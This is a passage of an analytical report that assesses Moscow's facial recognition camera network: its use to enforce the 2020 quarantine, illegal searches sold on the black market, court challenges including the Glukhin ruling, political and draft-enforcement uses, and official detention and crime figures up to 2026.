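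Minin also claimed that NtechLab's technology could identify people from their silhouette alone "80 percent of the time". But Kukharenko told ABC News that the company hoped to introduce silhouette analysis soon, to spot crowds and people standing too close together. It therefore probably played no part in catching the 200.

### From the laboratory to the street

The NIST tests are good evidence about the algorithms but much weaker evidence about how well they worked with Moscow's cameras. The people in the mask test were mostly looking at the camera, and the main database in the search test consisted of police mugshots taken with an attendant present. When Grother and colleagues used poorer webcam pictures in the search test, typical miss rates were two to three times as high. That test did not include video. A camera above a Moscow street films people who are moving, looking at their phones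 or walking away, often in bad light.

Faces are probably easier to recognise on entrance cameras than on street cameras, since entrance cameras film people at close range as they approach a door. They would film the back of a resident's head on the way out and the face on the way back, which fits the story of the traveller whom police visited after he took out his rubbish. The city could also have reduced false alerts by comparing the faces at each entrance only with those of quarantined people who lived there, but neither DIT nor NtechLab said whether it did.

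Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, did not dismiss the Russian claims in comments to ABC News. But Konaev doubted how widely the system could do what officials described, because new technology usually becomes less accurate when it is used on a large scale. Konaev said that reporting the system as its makers were selling it "is doing marketing for them".

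The developers stressed that the software needed little computing power, and told ABC News that it worked with ordinary CCTV equipment. Three developers said that cities with such a system had enough capacity to monitor quarantine too. These are reasonable answers to whether Moscow had enough computers, but not to Konaev's doubt about accuracy. To answer that, the developers would have needed to publish error rates from the cameras themselves. In October 2020, Human Rights Watch (2020) called on the government to publish verifiable statistics on the system's performance.

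### Two searches bought on the black market

Two people who paid for illegal access to the real system came closest to testing it from outside. Andrey Kaganskikh bought a search in late 2019 for the news outlet MBK Media. He received 238 possible matches from 140 cameras, with an overall accuracy rating of 67%, according to Meduza's *As Moscow’s facial recognition system activates, journalists find access to it* (2019). None of the matches was him, and many appeared to be women. He confirmed that the results came from the real network by checking the camera codes against the city's public register.

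If 67% had been the probability that each picture showed Kaganskikh, about 160 of them should have been of him. The rating more likely measured resemblance, and he agreed that many of the strangers had similar wrinkles or noses. He suggested, plausibly, that none of the 3,000 or so cameras then connected may have filmed him. As Grother and colleagues point out, a search that always returns its closest candidates will produce lookalikes even when the right person is absent. His experience is therefore poor evidence about live alerts, which depend on a threshold, but it does show that an officer could not rely on a match from such a search without checking it.

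Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, repeated the experiment in 2020 with the full network running. She paid 16,000 rubles ($200) and received the results two days later. Her lawyers told the journalist Umberto Bacchi that she got 79 snapshots that "positively identified her", with times and addresses covering the previous month. Human Rights Watch, however, reported that the data came from 79 cameras and was correct in 71% of cases. If each camera produced one result, about 56 were right and 23 were wrong.

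The lower figure is more credible because it is more precise and because Kuznetsova's side had little to gain from admitting errors. Those results were still enough to reveal her home, workplace and daily routine. The jump from no correct results to 56 fits Kaganskikh's prediction that the system would find him easily once it had 100,000 cameras, but two searches with different photographs cannot prove that the extra cameras caused it. Her results also went back a month, so the system must have kept some images or face records for much longer than the five days the city normally stored video.

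Kaganskikh told ABC News that a search like his cost about $40–70. The Moscow Times' *For Sale* (2019) reported that sellers were offering live access to any single camera, with five days of recordings, for tens of dollars, and a login for the entire network for 30,000 rubles ($470). Kaganskikh said that the sellers were police officers and officials with access to the city's data centre, and that the weakness that let them copy links to the footage had existed since at least 2016.

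DIT told Bacchi that illegal access was rare and that it sent reports of it for investigation. Roskomsvoboda counted at least seven Moscow residents whose data had been on sale in 2020. After Kuznetsova's case became public, the authorities opened a criminal investigation into two police officers for abuse of office and violation of privacy.

### Did it reduce infections?

Baranov's figure of 200 counts people who broke quarantine, not infections prevented. Meduza described them as people at risk of having caught the virus. Russia had 114 confirmed cases on the day he spoke, so many of the 200 cannot have been confirmed patients. Someone who took out the rubbish was also unlikely to infect anybody, even if he was ill.

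The cameras might have done more good by deterring people from going out than by catching those who did. To measure this, a study would need to compare similar people in quarantine, some with facial recognition at their doors and some without. Moscow's case counts are a poor substitute, because the city was also testing arrivals, tracing contacts and sending police to people's homes, and at the end of March it told nearly everyone to stay home.

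Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian digital rights group, told Light that the city needed infrared cameras more urgently because they could help with diagnosis by detecting fevers. Facial recognition could only look for people whom officials had already put on a list, so it could not help with travellers who had gone unchecked at the airport or infected people who had not been tested.

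## Did the pandemic speed up the system and make it normal?

Moscow's biggest expansion of facial recognition came before anyone was under quarantine. In April 2019 officials announced that the number of cameras with facial recognition would rise to 105,000, and the full system was running by January 2020. The pandemic therefore can't explain the size of the network used to monitor the first quarantined travellers. It could have sped up later expansion, or made courts, lawmakers and residents readier to accept the cameras, but the evidence for these two effects is quite different.

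### Growth in Moscow after March 2020

According to the European Court of Human Rights, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 surveillance cameras had live facial recognition by 1 September 2020. If that is right, the city connected some 70,000 cameras in eight months, most of them during the pandemic. The court puts the total at more than 220,000 in 2022.

Other sources describe much slower growth. In late 2020 Bacchi still put the number at just over 105,000. Human Rights Watch's *Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* (2021) cites a Moscow government figure of 125,000 cameras whose video went through analysis software. The court may have confused the number of facial recognition cameras with the total for cameras of all kinds, which was also 175,000 in January 2020. The number of cameras had no bearing on the case, so neither side had much reason to dispute it. The city's own figure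 seems more reliable, and it implies growth of about a fifth in 20 months.

Even the court's figure would be weak evidence that the virus sped up the system's expansion. Before the pandemic, the city was already aiming for 200,000 cameras, and the number with facial recognition had just grown from a few thousand to 105,000. Showing an acceleration would require evidence of a decision that officials made because of the virus, such as adding money or setting an earlier deadline.

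Human Rights Watch says the newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2020 that Moscow would put facial recognition cameras in trams and in a quarter of its metro trains. Regional authorities would install them in public spaces and at the entrances of apartment buildings in ten pilot cities. The stated purpose of these plans was public safety, not health.

### The spread to other regions

The pandemic may have mattered more outside the capital. In July 2020, Agora counted 12 regions that had used facial recognition to find quarantine violators, according to Meduza. Altogether, 61 regions had used some additional surveillance technology, and 24 of them had introduced digital passes. Agora ranked Moscow, the surrounding region, Bashkortostan and Primorye highest for surveillance, The Moscow Times reported.

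Meduza's summary doesn't show how many regions bought cameras to enforce quarantine and how many only added quarantined people to an existing watchlist. One developer estimated that adding them took only two or three days.

The link between the virus and new cameras is clearer in Nizhny Novgorod. Luxmoore reported that in May 2020 the regional authorities made beauty salons, barbers and other service businesses install cameras at their own expense before they could reopen. The cameras were to feed a central database so that officials could check social distancing. The region would hardly have demanded this without an epidemic, although Luxmoore doesn't describe any face matching.

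Facial recognition itself spread slowly at first. In September 2021, well over a year after the first lockdown, only a little more than 5,000 cameras outside Moscow had it, according to Human Rights Watch. ComNews reported in *NtechLab's Artificial Intelligence Helped Find More Than 8,000 Criminals in the Novosibirsk Region* (2026) that the system covered 5,000 cameras in that region alone by November 2026, so most of the regional growth came after September 2021.

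NtechLab's software was still spreading to more regions in late 2026. In September the company announced that the software was in use in Kyzyl, the capital of Tuva, to look for criminals and missing people (CNews, *NtechLab's Neural Network Will Make the Streets and Parks of Tuva Safer*, 2026). ComNews mentions first projects in the Kaluga region, and in November CNews reported that the Tomsk region would adopt the system too.

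Moscow would probably have built its network without the pandemic, but the quarantine gave the city a widely publicised trial under real conditions. Damir Gainutdinov, a lawyer who worked on the Agora report, told Meduza that the "test-drive" was over and that the authorities had most likely judged it a success. He also pointed to a commercial motive, since the companies that had sold the cameras, data centres and programs needed them to be used.

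The pandemic could plausibly have sped up the system and made it normal, but it is hard to trace a later contract back to the quarantine. ComNews' report on Novosibirsk promotes the software by citing arrests and missing children who were found, and doesn't mention the epidemic. If the quarantine helped sell the system, it probably did so by making officials more confident that it could run across a whole city.

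### The courts had mostly decided already

On 3 March 2020, two days before the mayor's first general quarantine decree, a Moscow court dismissed a suit in which the activist Alyona Popova and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov sought a ban on facial recognition at protests and other mass events. Their lawyer, Kirill Koroteev, concluded that there were "no legal defenses for facial recognition complaints", The Moscow Times reported. The city was already using the cameras to check on people in quarantine while the case was in progress.

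The dispute went back to an authorised rally on 29 September 2019 that drew at least 20,000 people. Popova and Milov said that everyone had to pass through metal detectors with cameras at eye level. According to Koroteev, a DIT representative confirmed at a hearing in January that the city had used facial recognition at the rally.

In July 2020 they applied to the European Court of Human Rights. According to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged*, they argued that collecting protesters' biometric data without safeguards violated the right to privacy and freedom of assembly, and that doing so at an opposition rally also discriminated against people for their political views.

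The pandemic did not cause these defeats. Popova had lost her first suit in November 2019, before the virus was known, and the judges in March were ruling on a protest. The pandemic did play a part in the Elistratova case in June, when a judge accepted a camera match as grounds for a penalty and justified this partly by the emergency.

### Is a face without a name personal data?

DIT's main legal defence was that it handled no personal data because nobody there knew anyone's name, so the legal rules on biometric data did not apply to it. The department held the video, and the police held the list of wanted people. When the software matched a face on the video to a photograph on the list, DIT passed the match to the police, who identified the person. DIT told Bacchi that its recordings contained only images.

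The activists replied that Russian law requires a person's consent before anyone processes their biometric data. The law's wording favours them. In the European Court's summary, it defines biometric data as information about a person's physical characteristics "that can be used to identify that person". This covers data that could identify someone even if a particular official doesn't have the person's name, and a face template has hardly any use other than identification. Moscow courts nevertheless sided with DIT, according to Human Rights Watch.

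But winning the consent argument might not have stopped the cameras, because the same law lets the authorities process biometric data without consent for the administration of justice, security, counterterrorism, transport security and police search operations, among other purposes. These exceptions easily cover a search for a murder suspect. Public health is not among those the court lists, so it is much harder to use them to justify a check on a healthy traveller who has taken out the rubbish. The consent argument was therefore probably stronger against the quarantine checks than against ordinary police work.

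In April 2020 Russia's parliament passed a law on experiments with artificial intelligence that allowed Moscow to test new technology, including facial recognition, free of most restrictions on personal data. Koroteev told Human Rights Watch that the law had made the city's authorities "feel like they can do whatever they want". It loosened the rules just as the city was using the cameras on thousands of people who were not suspected of a crime, though the timing doesn't prove that the law was a response to the virus.

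### What Sobyanin promised to delete

On 4 June 2020, with the lockdown about to end, Sobyanin told TASS that the city would destroy all the personal data in the Social Monitoring app and the digital pass system. He allowed for some use of the data "in exceptional circumstances". Luxmoore's account of the promise names only those two systems and doesn't mention the photographs of people in quarantine, the templates made from those photographs or the record of where cameras had recorded those people.

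The promise, as reported, therefore did not cover the camera watchlists. DIT's five-day storage limit applied to video, but a watchlist photograph is a separate file that the police or health officials might keep. Anna Kuznetsova's lawyers also pointed out in court that her black-market search had returned results older than the limit allowed.

Destroying the city's own copy would not have helped people whose details had already leaked. In May Kommersant reported that anyone could find the names and passport details of thousands of self-isolation violators through a database of fines. Four days after Sobyanin's promise, President Vladimir Putin signed a law creating a single federal register of data on Russian citizens. Luxmoore wrote that the register would include images from facial recognition cameras.

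Human Rights Watch warned in March 2020 that the expanded surveillance might outlast the pandemic, given Russia's earlier enthusiasm for it. In July, Agora predicted more specifically that the authorities could use the experience and equipment from the quarantine to bring back close surveillance quickly in any future "emergency", including mass protests, and that they might not even need to declare one.

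### What Muscovites thought

In August 2020 the Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, found that about half of Muscovites approved of facial recognition because it helped fight crime. Bacchi reported that only 7% of respondents in a September survey voiced concern about civil rights and democratic freedom. But Popova's petition for a national ban gathered more than 100,000 signatures.

The polls show considerable support for facial recognition a few months after the lockdown, but without a similar poll from 2019, they can't show whether the lockdown created that support. The people who approved gave crime as their reason, so they may have felt the same before the pandemic. The 7% figure is even less useful here, because Bacchi's description suggests that the question was about rights in general, not cameras.

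People can also get used to cameras without approving of them. Residents could not opt out of a camera above their own front door, and the rulings against Popova gave them little reason to think complaining would help.

### Glukhin and the political use of the cameras

The best-documented political case is older than the pandemic. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the charge. The next day, the metro police's anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. He was not named in them, but within two days the police had his name and home address.

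On 30 August police arrested Glukhin at a metro station. He said the officers told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 rubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because nobody had offered another explanation for how they identified him so quickly and the Russian government did not deny his account even when the judges asked. Its lawyers also cited the decree that put such cameras in the metro, which the court took as an implicit admission. The court's conclusion is an inference, not a technical finding, but it is reasonable because only the government could have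 produced the records.

In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that using live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and that catching a peaceful man who had committed a minor offence did not meet that standard. The judges also had "strong doubts" about Russian law, which set no limits on whom the police could look for or why.

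The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether facial recognition is acceptable in general. A quarantine case might have gone differently, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows some interference with private life to protect health. But the city would have had to explain why it needed live recognition to enforce a rule about taking out rubbish, and the lack of legal limits would have been just as much of a problem. The ruling had little power over Moscow because Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022 and left the convention that September.

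Political use of facial recognition became more common after 2020. OVD-Info, in a report quoted in the judgment, counted 219 cases in 2018 in which police detained protesters after an event, usually one or two people at a time. It found that the practice became widespread in 2020 and attributed the rise to facial recognition and better monitoring of social networks. After the protests of January 2021 over Navalny's arrest, police detained people at work, in cafes and on trains, and took one person out of a school lesson.

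Direct proof is scarce in these cases too. Police typically write in their reports that an officer "identified" someone from a video, without explaining how. Human Rights Watch found media reports that the authorities had used facial recognition data to detain or prosecute more than a dozen people, including passers-by, after the January protests. Some of these people said police had stopped them before a protest because they were on a list of repeat participants.

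In 2020 Moscow used facial recognition against people who broke quarantine, a minor offence that had nothing to do with politics. This is a counterexample to OVD-Info's argument that the real aim must be to persecute opponents, since the police did not use the technology widely for minor offences such as jaywalking. Enforcing the quarantine made the cameras look like a general tool for enforcing rules, which is probably the main way the pandemic helped make them normal.

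In October 2022, after Putin had called up reservists for the war in Ukraine, Human Rights Watch reported that the Moscow authorities were using facial recognition to find men evading the draft. The existing technology could do this once the men's photographs were added to the watchlist.

In August 2021, Moscow invited bids for an upgrade that would let police follow a person's movements, find people who often appeared with them, and filter searches by gender, age or race. DIT said the aim was a safer city and better data protection.

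Mistakes also became part of ordinary policing. In October 2020 police in the metro detained, searched and fingerprinted Sergey Mezhuyev after a false match. He said the system had compared his face with a rough composite sketch, and that officers warned him his troubles would continue until they found the right man. A month later a guard at a shopping mall stopped Anton Leushin as a suspected thief, and police questioned him for six hours before he proved his alibi. The mall may have had its own system, so only Mezhuyev's case clearly involves the public network.

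### The officials' figures for 2026

In August 2026 Sobyanin said that a system called Sfera had helped to detain more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list in a year. That figure covers all 60 regions where Sfera runs video surveillance at major transport sites, though press coverage can easily give the impression that it was Moscow's total (Vesti.ru, *Sobyanin Reports 30,000 Detained Thanks to Facial Recognition System*). Sobyanin was leading the ruling party's list in an election at the time, and Vesti.ru tagged the article as campaign material.

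On 26 November he gave different figures, which apparently cover Moscow alone. Since 2021, he said, police had used facial recognition to detain more than 18,600 wanted people and find more than 2,300 missing people (Moskva News Agency, *Sobyanin Presents to Putin AI Services That Help Run the City*, 2026).

| Official claim | Area | Period | Average per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 221 wanted suspects detected | Moscow metro | July 2021 | 221 | Human Rights Watch |
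| More than 18,600 wanted people detained | Apparently Moscow | 2021 to November 2026 | about 260 | Moskva News Agency |
| More than 30,000 wanted people detained | 60 regions | Year to August 2026 | about 2,500 | Vesti.ru |
| About 4,000 offenders detained | Novosibirsk region | January to October 2026 | about 400 | ComNews |

The two Moscow figures are roughly consistent, and both are far above the eight wanted people that the police chief reported for all of 2019. The Novosibirsk figure is harder to believe. The region has 5,000 cameras and Moscow has many times more, yet the region reports more detentions a month than Moscow has averaged. This may be partly because ComNews counts a broader group, criminals "including" those on the federal wanted list. Moscow's average also covers several years, whereas Novosibirsk's numbers tripled between 2024 and 2025.

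ComNews puts the software's accuracy at "more than 99.9%". This figure has the same problem as NtechLab's "1 in 15 million" in 2020. If 99.9% meant one false alert per 1,000 passing faces, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would produce 100 false alerts a day.

Sobyanin's claims about crime go much further. He said that car thefts in Moscow had fallen 47-fold and partly credited facial recognition (Moskva 24, *Sobyanin Says Car Thefts in Moscow Have Fallen 47-Fold*, 2026). At an AI conference on 26 November, he told Putin that the system had cut crime, including theft and robbery, by tens of times. Putin agreed, saying "It helps a lot, really," according to Lenta.ru, but added no evidence for the claim.

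These claims come from officials, and neither Vesti.ru nor Lenta.ru reports any independent check of them or any comparison between places with and without the cameras. Detention figures can't show whether the cameras reduce crime, because police may catch more wanted people while the number of crimes stays the same. The cameras may well deter thieves who expect to be identified, as Sobyanin argues. But car thefts could also have fallen because cars have become harder to steal or because cameras read number plates, and Sobyanin gave the main credit to the police. Facial recognition could explain most of the fall only if most of the fall happened after 2020.

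### From the watchlist to the ticket gate

By 2026 Muscovites were also using facial recognition for convenience. In June, Sobyanin said that passengers would be able to pay by biometrics on all of the Moscow Central Diameters, the city's cross-town rail lines, by the end of the year, according to Moskva 24. Passengers who sign up have agreed to be scanned, unlike people who walk past a street camera, but paying this way still makes face scans an ordinary part of commuting.

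Migrants have much less choice. In August, Moskva 24 reported that 11 regions were introducing Moscow's biometric system to control migrants' entry into the country and their movements within a region. Radio Azattyk's *Russia's Interior Ministry Reports Detaining 140 Migrants in the Moscow Metro* describes a raid in which police used what the ministry called the "newest technology". This may have been facial recognition, but the phrase is too vague to be sure. The control system resembles the 2020 quarantine more closely than the raid does, because it also lets the authorities check the movements of a whole category of people, most of them not suspected of a crime.
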